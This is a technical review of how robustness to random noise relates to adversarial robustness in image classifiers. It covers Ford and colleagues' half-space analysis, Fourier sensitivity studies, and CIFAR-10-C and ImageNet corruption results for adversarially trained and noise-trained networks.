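The error set $E$ contains every input that a model classifies wrongly. Let $p$ be the distribution of ordinary images and $q$ a distribution of corrupted ones, such as photographs with Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues define two quantities:

$$\text{corruption robustness}=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim q}[x\notin E],\qquad \text{adversarial robustness}=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim p}[d(x,E)>\varepsilon],$$

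where $d(x,E)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest error. The first depends on how much of the noise distribution the error set takes up, and the second on how close the set comes to ordinary images. Both assume that the corruption leaves the correct label unchanged.

The error rate in random noise predicts the distance to the nearest adversarial example only if the set of errors has a suitable shape, because errors too rare to show up in random noise can still lie close to every photograph.

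### The distance to a flat boundary

The simplest such shape is a half-space. Take an image $x_0$ and add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $n$ values. If the model is linear, its boundary is a flat plane and $E$ is everything on the far side. Let $d$ be the distance from $x_0$ to the plane. Only the component of the noise at right angles to the plane can carry the image across. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this component is a normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The error rate $\mu$ is the probability that it exceeds $d$:

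$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d(x_0,E)=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Its inverse is negative for error rates under one half, so the distance is positive.

Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear model with an error rate of 1 per cent in noise of $\sigma=0.1$. The nearest error is at an L2 distance of $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(0.01)\approx0.23$. This distance does not depend on the number of dimensions $n$, but the length of a typical noise vector does, because it is about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$. In three dimensions that is 0.17, less than the distance to the error. For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, it is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the error. An attacker can reach the error with a much smaller perturbation than the noise because all of it can go in the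 one direction that affects the model's answer, whereas random noise is spread over thousands of directions that are nearly all irrelevant.

The distance to the decision boundary also grows very slowly as the error rate falls, so a model that looks almost perfect in noise can still be easy to attack. With $\sigma=0.1$, reducing the error rate from 1 per cent to one in a million increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.48. Ford and colleagues calculate that keeping the nearest error more than 5 away would take an error rate below $10^{-15}$, even in heavy noise of $\sigma=0.6$.

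Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already proved the square-root relation for linear classifiers in *Robustness of classifiers*. They showed that the distance an image must move in a random direction before its classification changes is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the distance to the boundary, up to constants. If an attacker can search for the worst perturbation within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions, the factor falls to about $\sqrt{n/m}$. An attacker limited to a random subspace with 1 per cent of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times the minimum size. A frequency band is also a subspace, but it is fixed rather than random, so this factor is only a baseline for attacks confined to a band.

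Fawzi and colleagues extended the proof to curved boundaries under a strict condition. For a single random direction and an image of CIFAR-10's size, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times the distance to the nearest error. Their estimates were still accurate for the trained networks they tested. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise.

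### How closely neural networks follow the prediction

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on networks whose boundaries are not flat. For each test image they found the noise level $\sigma$ that caused errors 1 per cent of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error within an L2 distance of 1. The formula predicts a distance of 2.33 times $\sigma$. On CIFAR-10 they compared a network with standard training, one trained on Gaussian noise of up to $\sigma=0.4$, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. On ImageNet they compared Inception v3 networks trained with and without noise.

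Most images fell close to the predicted line. The adversarially trained network deviated from it the most, with its nearest errors farther away than its error rate in noise implied. Adversarial training and noise training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but adversarial training had more effect on the distance, and noise training had more effect on the tolerated noise. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove errors close to an image more than it removes errors in noise generally. Some of the gap may be an artefact, since PGD can miss the nearest error and overstate the distance.

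Individual images can depart further from the formula. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, noise of $\sigma=0.08$ made the network misclassify it as a miniature poodle 0.1 per cent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could choose any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind of lemur. The error rate for one wrong class can predict the distance to that class, but the nearest error may belong to a different class.

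### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, gives a result that does not depend on the shape of the boundary. Let $q$ be the distribution of noisy copies of $x_0$, and let $E$ be any error set with probability $\mu<\tfrac12$ under $q$. Then for every $\varepsilon\ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim q}[d(x,E)\le\varepsilon]\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right).$$

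The right side reaches one half at $\varepsilon=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, so the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most this value, which is the same expression as before. Equality holds when $E$ is a half-space.

In the CIFAR-10 example, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error, whatever the model. But these copies are typically 5.54 from the clean photograph, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the photograph is from an error. A classifier could be right about everything within 5.71 of the photograph and wrong about everything beyond. It would make errors on about 1 per cent of the noisy copies, and a typical copy would be only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the photograph would be 5.71 from one. The theorem therefore proves the "natural consequence" in the paper's title only for noisy images. For clean images,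 it is an observed regularity.

To compare real networks with the bound, Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and ran 200 steps of PGD from each copy. In all five networks, the median distance from a noisy copy to an error was close to the maximum the bound allows. Moving errors much further from noisy images therefore requires a lower error rate in noise. That lower error rate accounted for most of the improvement that adversarial training made around noisy CIFAR-10 images.

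A comparable theorem for clean images would need an exact description of how photographs are distributed, which nobody has. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proved one for a simple synthetic dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. They showed that, for any model on that dataset, the ordinary error rate sets an upper limit on the average distance to the nearest mistake.

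Errors in noise are also hard to remove. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise of $\sigma=0.15$, it correctly classified 99.9 per cent of the noisy training images but only 77.5 per cent of noisy test images.

### Noise accuracy as a check on defences

If robustness to random noise and robustness to adversarial examples improve together, a defence that does not improve accuracy in noise is suspect. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences this way. These included JPEG compression, reducing the number of brightness levels, smoothing, moving pixels around, random resizing and padding, and a trained denoiser. Earlier research had shown that these defences made gradients vanish, so attacks such as PGD failed even though adversarial examples still existed. None of the defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, whereas training on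 noise did.

The check uses no gradients, so it avoids the weakness that had misled the defences' designers. A tester adds noise and counts the model's mistakes. In the conference version of their paper, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) recommend error in noise as a measure that is practical to compute.

Adversarial training can improve accuracy in random noise. On the shot-noise images of CIFAR-10-C, Mądry and colleagues' network was 82.8 per cent accurate, compared with 59.3 per cent for a network with standard training, although it did worse in fog and low contrast. A network trained on mild Gaussian noise reached 91.8 per cent on the same images, so the model that is most accurate in noise is not necessarily the one that best withstands an attack.

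### The MNIST exception

MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and nearly all of their pixels are close to pure black or white. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network resists small L-infinity perturbations, but Ford and colleagues found that it does worse than a network with standard training on most kinds of noise.

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
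|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma=0.3$ | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, which blackens random pixels | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise confined to the data's 100 main directions of variation | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random spatial distortion | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network appears to have learned to threshold its input, treating each pixel as either black or white. Suppose it rounds at 0.5. An attacker who can change each value by at most 0.3 cannot push a pure black or white pixel across the threshold, so rounding removes the perturbation. Gaussian noise of $\sigma=0.3$ is unbounded, and it pushes about 5 per cent of pixels across the threshold, or some 37 of the 784 in an image. Rounding then flips each of these from black to white or back.

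Thresholding makes the network's response a series of steps, which is very far from linear, so the half-space formula does not apply. The defence stops the permitted attacks without hiding gradients from the tester, but it would still fail the noise check. It depends on images with two brightness levels and doesn't carry over to photographs. It does show that a model can gain robustness in one Lp ball through a method that makes it worse at almost everything outside that ball.

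### Whether the two kinds of robustness move together in newer models

Researchers disagreed from the start about whether adversarial robustness is connected to robustness against common perturbations in general. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two are independent. However, their common perturbations included blur, rotation and loss of contrast, while the half-space argument concerns only random noise.

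Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets for *PRBench* and measured both accuracy under attack and the probability that a correct answer remains correct under random noise. The results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise that changes each pixel value by at most 0.03 or 0.1. The strongest attack is AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks that RobustBench uses.

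| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct answers that survive noise of 0.03 | Correct answers that survive noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 61.7% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 82.3% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 96.6% |

Adversarial training improved both measures, while noise training improved only one. The zero in the second row is compatible with Ford and colleagues' finding that noise training moves errors somewhat further from the image. Accuracy under attack does not rise until the errors around an image are outside the permitted ball, and their distance from the image grows slowly as the error rate in noise falls.

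The noise columns make adversarial training look better than it is, because they leave out images that the model gets wrong before any noise is added. Multiplying by the accuracy on unaltered images gives a rough figure for the whole test set. In noise of 0.1, the adversarially trained model still does best, with about 81 per cent against 58 per cent for standard training. In noise of 0.03, standard training does better, with about 93 per cent against 84 per cent. The claim in *PRBench* that noise robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training therefore holds for how often correct answers stay correct under noise, but not for overall accuracy in faint noise.

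Accuracy in random noise and accuracy under attack can also move in opposite directions among adversarially trained models. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) generate training examples with a mixture of random and gradient steps, then give less weight to the examples with the highest loss. Compared with PGD training of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, their method raised robustness to the strongest noise they tested from 77.0 to 80.6 per cent but lowered accuracy under a PGD attack from 45.8 to 32.5 per cent. If the boundaries were flat, moving the errors closer to the images would have increased the error rate in noise. The change in training must therefore have altered the shape of the error set as well as its distance from the images.

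*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) found a different separation, between ordinary and robust accuracy, in fine-tuning, which adapts a model already trained on one large dataset to a new task. The researchers used seven methods to fine-tune 231 models built from a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). They attacked the models repeatedly during training with PGD at an L-infinity epsilon of 1/255. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, several methods brought ordinary accuracy to about 90 per cent within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25 per cent near step 400 and then fell to about 10 per cent.

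To measure robustness to distribution shift, Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on one style of image, such as clip art or real photographs, and tested them on the others. Accuracy on the other styles rose with ordinary accuracy and then levelled off, whereas accuracy under attack fell steeply. This is good evidence that adversarial robustness and robustness to a change of style can diverge during training. It does not test Ford and colleagues' prediction, because the study included no noisy images or adversarially trained models.

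### What noise error can and cannot stand in for

A low error rate in noise is weak evidence that no adversarial example is near. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, consider a flat boundary at distance $\varepsilon$ and noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ around the image. They prove that the chance of an error is at most

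$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10-sized image and noise five times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, the bound is about $3\times10^{-28}$, too small for any practical amount of sampling to reveal an error. For noise to cause errors 1% of the time, its typical length must be about 24 times the distance to the boundary on CIFAR-10, and about 167 times for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. A model can therefore get a perfect score when tested in fainter noise and still be easy to attack.

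Sutton and colleagues' experiments also show that a flat boundary is only a rough approximation. They trained small networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and applied 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable image. When these were up to five times the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation they had found, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error on 2.6 per cent of vulnerable test images in a typical class pair. At up to ten times the size, the figure was 40.6 per cent, whereas a flat boundary would give at most about 0.02 per cent. Either their attack missed closer errors or the boundaries curve towards the images. Noise error indicates the scale of the distance to the nearest error, but measuring that distance still requires an attack.

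Noise error can provide a guarantee if one changes the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier that returns whichever answer the original network gives most often on noisy copies of the image. If the original gives the leading answer with probability $p_A>\tfrac12$, the new classifier's answer cannot change within an L2 distance of

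$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

With $p_A=1-\mu$, this is the half-space formula. The two formulas match because, of all networks with the same $p_A$, a linear one loses its majority soonest as the image moves, so any other network is at least as safe after smoothing. On ImageNet, this method guaranteed correct answers for 49 per cent of test images within a radius of 0.5. The guarantee covers only the smoothed network, and the original may have errors much closer. Each prediction also requires many noisy copies of the image to estimate $p_A$.

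For an ordinary photograph classifier, accuracy in noise is useful mainly as a warning that a defence may be flawed. If a defence greatly improves accuracy under attack but not in noise, it probably obscures gradients, unless a mechanism like thresholding explains the difference. Good accuracy in noise does not show that a defence works, because training on noise can produce it without stopping a strong attack.

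The half-space formula also relies on noise that spreads equally in all directions. Fog and reduced contrast move an image mainly along a few low-frequency directions. A model can be accurate on images with Gaussian noise and still fail along those directions, because little of the noise lies along them.

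## Sensitivity to high and low frequencies before and after adversarial training

Yin and colleagues measured how networks from 2019 responded to each spatial frequency, with and without adversarial training. Their results are the main evidence for Gilmer and Hendrycks's claim that Lp robustness can make a model worse at other tasks. Gilmer also co-wrote the paper with Yin.

### What networks can learn from each end of the spectrum

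Yin and colleagues first trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on severely filtered images. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies, which reduces a photograph to soft blobs of colour. Networks still classified more than 30 per cent of these images correctly, out of 1,000 possible classes. A high-pass filter keeps only the fine detail. The result looks almost blank, and the researchers had to amplify the contrast to make the detail visible. Networks classified more than 50 per cent of these images correctly.

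A network trained on filtered images can only use what the filter leaves, so the experiment shows that both high and low frequencies carry usable information. It does not show that a network trained on ordinary photographs relies on either. Yin and colleagues hypothesized that the training method affects how much a network relies on each. Adversarial training and Gaussian noise augmentation, which adds random noise to the training images, both make fine detail unreliable during training. They should push a network towards using coarse structure, making it more robust to high-frequency damage and less robust to low-frequency damage.

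### Fourier heat maps

To test this, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to the test images and counted the errors. They drew each heat map as follows:

1. Choose a frequency $(i,j)$ and build $U_{i,j}$, a single wave of that frequency with an L2 length of 1. Its Fourier transform has at most two non-zero coefficients, at $(i,j)$ and at the mirror-image position.
2. Scale the wave to a fixed length $v$, choose its sign $r$ at random, and add it to each colour channel of a test image $X$:

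$$\widetilde{X}_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},\qquad r\in\{-1,1\}.$$

3. Do this for many test images and record the model's error rate.
4. Colour one cell of a chart according to that error rate, and repeat for every frequency, with the lowest in the centre.

All the waves have the same L2 norm, $v$, so differences between cells come from frequency alone. On CIFAR-10, each cell averaged errors over 1,000 images, and $v$ was 4, eight times the usual L2 limit of 0.5. The chart therefore measures average errors under large, visible waves rather than robust accuracy.

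The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and noise augmentation both greatly reduced errors at high frequencies, and also narrowed the range of low frequencies at which errors were rare. The harm at low frequencies was subtle, but it was larger in a second test, which used random noise of L2 norm 8 confined to part of the spectrum. When the noise occupied only the lowest three-by-three block of frequencies, the standard network's error rate was less than half that of either other network. With high-frequency noise, the standard network had the highest error rate.

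The ImageNet heat maps compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained on noise and showed a similar pattern. They cover only the 63 by 63 lowest frequencies, or waves of up to 31 cycles across the image. A 224-pixel image can contain waves of up to 112 cycles, so frequencies near the edge of the heat maps are only low to moderate on the full scale.

### Why convolutional networks respond to single waves

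Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, drew similar charts independently and offered a reason for the sensitivity. A convolutional layer slides a small filter over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. Consider a single row of $N$ pixels whose edges wrap around, and a filter with weights $h[m]$. If the input is a wave with $u$ cycles, the output at position $n$ is

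$$\sum_m h[m]\,e^{2\pi i u(n-m)/N}=\Big(\sum_m h[m]\,e^{-2\pi i um/N}\Big)e^{2\pi i un/N}.$$

When a wave enters a convolutional layer, the output is the same wave multiplied by a constant that depends on the filter and the frequency. Each wave passes through the layer separately, and some grow more than others. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that in a stack of such layers with nothing nonlinear between them, the perturbation of a given L2 size that changes the output most is a single wave, with some weighting of the colour channels. They show that this still holds with normalisation layers and with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If a layer skips positions as its filter slides, the worst perturbation combines a few waves.

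Real networks contain nonlinear steps, so the proof only suggests which perturbations might fool them. Tsuzuku and Sato therefore measured the fool ratio, the share of images for which a perturbation changes the network's prediction. On CIFAR-10, with no pixel value changing by more than 10/255, the most effective single wave changed between 51 and 82 per cent of predictions in four architectures, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for random noise. On ImageNet, with a limit of 20/255, one wave chosen for all images and all four architectures changed 62 to 76 per cent of predictions, compared with 15 to 20 per cent for random noise.

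Two comparisons suggest that the architecture matters. Changing one pixel by the full range had almost no effect, and multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions, mostly lacked the sensitive spots. An attacker can find an effective wave just by submitting images and reading the predicted labels. Yin and colleagues found that some waves with an L2 norm of 24 cut ImageNet accuracy below 10 per cent but left the pictures recognisable.

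On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato found that networks were relatively robust to high-frequency waves and more sensitive to low and middle ones. The high-frequency sensitivity in the Fourier chart of a standard CIFAR-10 network therefore does not extend to all images.

### Measuring sensitivity with gradients

A heat map requires a separate test for every frequency. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, obtain a similar profile from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Because the Fourier transform is a rotation of image space, transforming this gradient gives the gradient with respect to the wave coefficients. Writing $\hat g[u,v]$ for the transformed gradient and $r(u,v)$ for the radial frequency, rounded to a whole number, they define the sensitivity at radial frequency $k$ as

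$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|\hat g[u,v]|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1}|\hat g[u,v]|^2}$$

and average it over 1,000 validation images.

Standard networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to middle frequencies on ImageNet and to low frequencies on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Adversarial training made low frequencies dominant on all three, which extends Yin and colleagues' finding to more data and more architectures. However, $P_k$ is a share of the total, so the share at low frequencies can rise simply because the network has become much less sensitive to high ones. The gradient also describes only very small changes, while a heat map uses large waves. The claim that adversarial training makes networks worse at low frequencies in absolute terms therefore depends on the error rates.

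### Results on CIFAR-10-C

Common corruptions provide a more realistic test than single waves. Yin and colleagues tested their networks on 15 corruptions from CIFAR-10-C. Their set includes speckle noise and Gaussian blur instead of the standard list's Gaussian noise and frost. The table shows the networks' percentage accuracy on some of these corruptions, averaged over the five severity levels. AutoAugment, in the last column, applies a mixture of image transformations during training.

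| Test images | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96 | 94 | 87 | 97 |
| Speckle noise | 70 | 92 | 82 | 81 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |
| mCE (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

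Adversarial training raised mean accuracy from 77 to 81 per cent but worsened the mean corruption error (mCE) from 100 to 108. The two measures give conflicting results because mCE gives more weight to corruptions that the baseline network handles well, and Yin and colleagues used their own standard network as the baseline instead of AlexNet.

Adversarial training cut the error rate on glass blur from 43.2 to 19.8 per cent, but raised it on fog from 10.0 to 27.4 per cent. The glass blur improvement is larger in percentage points (23.4 against 17.4), but fog affects the mCE more because the mCE averages the ratios of each error rate to the baseline's. The ratio for glass blur is 0.46, which is 0.54 below the baseline's 1, while the ratio for fog is 2.73, which is 1.73 above it. Brightness has a ratio of 2.55, because its error rate rose from 5.1 to 13.0 per cent. Without fog and brightness,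 the adversarially trained network's mCE would be about 84 instead of 108.

Both summaries are valid, but reporting only one can make adversarial training look clearly good or clearly bad. Mean accuracy estimates the share of images that would be classified correctly if every corruption were equally common. The mCE penalises a method for doing worse on corruptions that were already handled well.

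Brightening barely affected the adversarially trained network, which scored 87.1 per cent on brightened images and 87.3 per cent on unaltered ones. Its ratio for brightness is poor because it makes more mistakes than the standard network even on unaltered images. Fog, by contrast, lowered its accuracy by nearly 15 points from its level on unaltered images, compared with 6 points for the standard network.

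Yin and colleagues plotted the change in accuracy under each corruption against the share of that corruption's energy at high frequencies. Adversarial training and noise augmentation tended to help more as that share rose. They then changed which frequencies reached a network by placing a filter in front of it. A low-pass filter that kept 15 by 15 coefficients raised CIFAR-10 accuracy in Gaussian blur from 73 to 89 per cent but lowered it in fog from 90 to 82 and in low contrast from 82 to 69. On ImageNet, a mild high-pass filter raised accuracy in fog from 57 to 65 per cent. These filtering results are stronger evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the frequencies deliberately.

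### The fog and contrast figures

Gilmer and Hendrycks state in their comment that adversarial training lowers accuracy in fog from 85.7 to 55.3 per cent. Those figures are actually for reduced contrast at the highest severity. Ford and colleagues, who measured them, label them as contrast, as do Yin and colleagues. In the heaviest fog, accuracy fell from 76.6 to 44.2 per cent. This loss of about 32 points is slightly larger than the 30-point loss for contrast, so the mistake does not weaken the argument.

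The full results of Ford and colleagues show how the damage grows with severity:

| Severity | Fog, standard | Fog, adversarial | Contrast, standard | Contrast, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 94.9% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 86.7% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 84.7% | 94.2% | 84.6% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 79.2% | 93.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 91.7% | 68.4% | 92.5% | 76.4% |
| 5 (heaviest) | 76.6% | 44.2% | 85.7% | 55.3% |

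At the mildest severity, adversarial training lowers accuracy by about 8 points, the same as on unaltered images, so this loss is not specific to fog or low contrast. The loss grows only as the fog thickens or the contrast drops, and this increase is evidence that adversarial training makes models more sensitive to low-frequency corruption.

Averaged over severities, adversarial training lowers accuracy in fog by nearly the same amount in both papers, from 90.4 to 72.7 per cent in Ford and colleagues' results and from 90.0 to 72.6 in Yin and colleagues'. On low-contrast images, the adversarially trained network scores 77.0 per cent in both papers, but the standard network scores 92.2 in one and 82.3 in the other. Adversarial training therefore appears to lower accuracy by either 15 points or 5. With Yin and colleagues' baseline, low contrast lowers the standard network's accuracy by more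 than the adversarially trained network's. Standard networks with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs can evidently differ a great deal in low contrast, so a comparison based on a single standard network is fragile. The fog result is better supported because the two papers agree on it.

JPEG compression can also hide how much noise training lowers accuracy in fog. Ford and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained on Gaussian noise, both on ImageNet. When they applied the heaviest fog directly in memory, the standard network was 51.0 per cent accurate and the noise-trained network 39.6 per cent. On the published JPEG files of the same corruption, the figures were 42.9 and 40.3 per cent. The gap is smaller because compression adds fine-grained artefacts, which hurt the standard network more.

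### Where the frequency account fails

Training on low-frequency noise can make a network less accurate in fog, which suggests that its weakness in fog is not simply a weakness at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues measured the typical strength of the fog corruption at each frequency and trained a network on random noise with the same strength at each. As the heat maps had led them to expect, this "fog noise" made the network more robust to individual low-frequency waves. But accuracy in actual fog fell at every severity, from 96 to 91 per cent in the lightest fog and from 74 to 46 per cent in the heaviest.

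Most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies, and accuracy falls much faster when a filter removes these than when it removes high ones. Yin and colleagues hypothesise that a network can therefore learn to ignore fine detail with little loss of accuracy, but cannot ignore broad shading without losing much of what it needs to recognise the object. They did not test this explanation separately.

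Part of the problem may be that the spectrum is an incomplete description of fog. The fog noise matched the typical strength of each wave, but it drew each wave's strength independently and did not reproduce how the waves line up to form patches of haze. Fog also has some fine structure, although most of its energy lies at low frequencies, which is what the label "low-frequency corruption" describes. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) redraws Yin and colleagues' chart of the fog corruption on a logarithmic scale and shows higher-frequency content that was invisible in the original.

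Krishnamachari and colleagues found another result that does not follow from the simple account. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 25 ImageNet classes and tested them on moderately corrupted images (severity 2). They trained one network without adversarial examples, using a penalty on sensitivity to middle and high frequencies.

| Training | Unaltered | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.6% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
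| Penalty on middle and high frequencies | 83.8% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial, L2 limit of 3 | 81.8% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

The adversarially trained network lost more than two-thirds of its accuracy in fog, a far larger fall than on CIFAR-10. The network with the penalty also relied mainly on low frequencies, yet it did slightly better than the standard network in fog and clearly better in low contrast. A shift towards low frequencies is therefore not enough to cause the failure. Adversarial training must change something else, perhaps how the network uses the low frequencies. The comparison covers one architecture and a small set of classes, but the 33-point gap between the two networks in fog is too large for a small difference in ordinary accuracy to explain.

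The frequency account is therefore more reliable for high-frequency corruptions than for low-frequency ones. It correctly predicts that adversarial training will help with noise and many kinds of blur. It also identifies a real weakness to fog and contrast changes, but it doesn't fully explain that weakness or provide a way to fix it.

### More varied training images

Yin and colleagues suggested training on a wider range of image changes. They tested AutoAugment, whose designers chose its transformations to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, but removed its brightness and contrast operations because the test includes them. The resulting network did better than the standard one on every corruption except pixelation, and its accuracy in fog and low contrast reached 95 per cent. On the 12 ImageNet corruptions they could run, AutoAugment raised average accuracy from 51 to 59 per cent.

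Variety is probably not the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all the corruptions they could generate except one, then tested each network on the one left out. Accuracy rose from 68 to 93 per cent for shot noise and from 82 to 90 for contrast, but only from 90.0 to 90.6 for fog. Some transformations may also resemble the test corruptions more than their names suggest. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, warn that augmentation methods can overlap substantially with the corruptions in the benchmark. Yin and colleagues note that the AutoAugment network did worse than the standard network at some frequencies in their heat maps.

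### Adversarial training with a smaller radius

Earlier comparisons mostly used public models trained at a perturbation limit chosen for robustness to attack, such as 8/255. Kireev and colleagues tuned the limit instead. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 with standard training averaged about 74.6 per cent accuracy. Adversarial training at an L-infinity limit of 8/255 gave 73.8 per cent, but a limit of 1/255 gave 82.7 and the best L2 limit, 0.1, gave 83.4. The smaller limits reduced accuracy on uncorrupted images only slightly, from 95.1 per cent with standard training to 93.6 at the best L2 limit.

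This is good evidence against the general claim that adversarial training harms robustness to corruptions. With a limit of 0.1, the summaries also no longer conflict. The mCE falls from 100 to about 79 when computed from Kireev and colleagues' results with their standard network as the baseline. But the gain did not carry over well to larger images. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best L2 limit raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5 to 48.4 per cent.

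Nor does a smaller radius remove the losses in fog and low contrast. They appeared at the smallest limit tested and grew with every increase:

| L2 limit in training | Mean of 15 corruptions | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard) | 74.6% | 47.1% | 88.5% | 76.4% |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 59.6% | 86.7% | 72.3% |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 83.4% | 77.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 79.4% | 83.8% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
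| 1 | 73.7% | 78.4% | 54.1% | 44.0% |

At a perturbation limit of 0.1, accuracy falls by 1.5 points on clean images, but by 11 points in fog and 13 at low contrast. A general loss of accuracy therefore explains little of the drop on these two corruptions. Kireev and colleagues state that L2 adversarial training improves accuracy on all four groups of corruptions, but in their results average accuracy on the weather group falls from 86.3 to 85.8 per cent, because the loss in fog outweighs the gains in snow and frost.

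Changing the training procedure can help more than changing the perturbation limit. AdvProp keeps separate normalisation layers for ordinary and adversarial training images. In the same comparison, it averaged 82.9 per cent accuracy. Its accuracy in fog was 88.2 per cent, almost the same as with standard training, but its accuracy under contrast changes still fell to 68.6 per cent. The loss of accuracy in fog therefore results from the usual way of carrying out adversarial training and is not inherent in using adversarial examples.

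Combining methods gave the highest averages. AugMix, which mixes several transformed copies of each training image, reached 88.6 per cent with an added term that rewards consistent predictions. Adding adversarial perturbations both to the image and inside the network raised the average to 89.6 per cent.

### Vision transformers and large pretrained models

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, and Tsuzuku and Sato's explanation depends on convolution. Vision transformers work on patches, so they could respond differently to each frequency. In the gradient profiles of Krishnamachari and colleagues, a standard vision transformer trained on ImageNet was sensitive to middle and high frequencies, while the sensitivity of several convolutional networks declined towards the high frequencies.

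Before adversarial training, CLIP, a widely used model trained on images and their captions, follows the older pattern. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, computed its loss gradient at each frequency and found that the gradient was strong well into the middle and high range. They also searched each frequency band for the perturbation that most changed CLIP's internal description of an image. Low-frequency perturbations changed it little, especially when the perturbation size was limited to less than 4/255.

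Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, compared the first layer of standard CLIP with that of FARE, an adversarially fine-tuned version. They took the Fourier transform of each layer's filters and subtracted one set of magnitudes from the other. FARE's filters amplified low frequencies more and high frequencies less, as Yin and colleagues would have predicted, so its first layer works partly as a low-pass filter. This measurement is possible because CLIP's first layer is a convolution that covers one patch at a time, but it doesn't show how the later layers treat each frequency.

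Not all models show this pattern before adversarial training. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) tested three transformer architectures on CIFAR-10 and found that attacks worked mainly through low and middle frequencies. For transformers, as for convolutional networks, the dataset and training seem to matter as much as the architecture.

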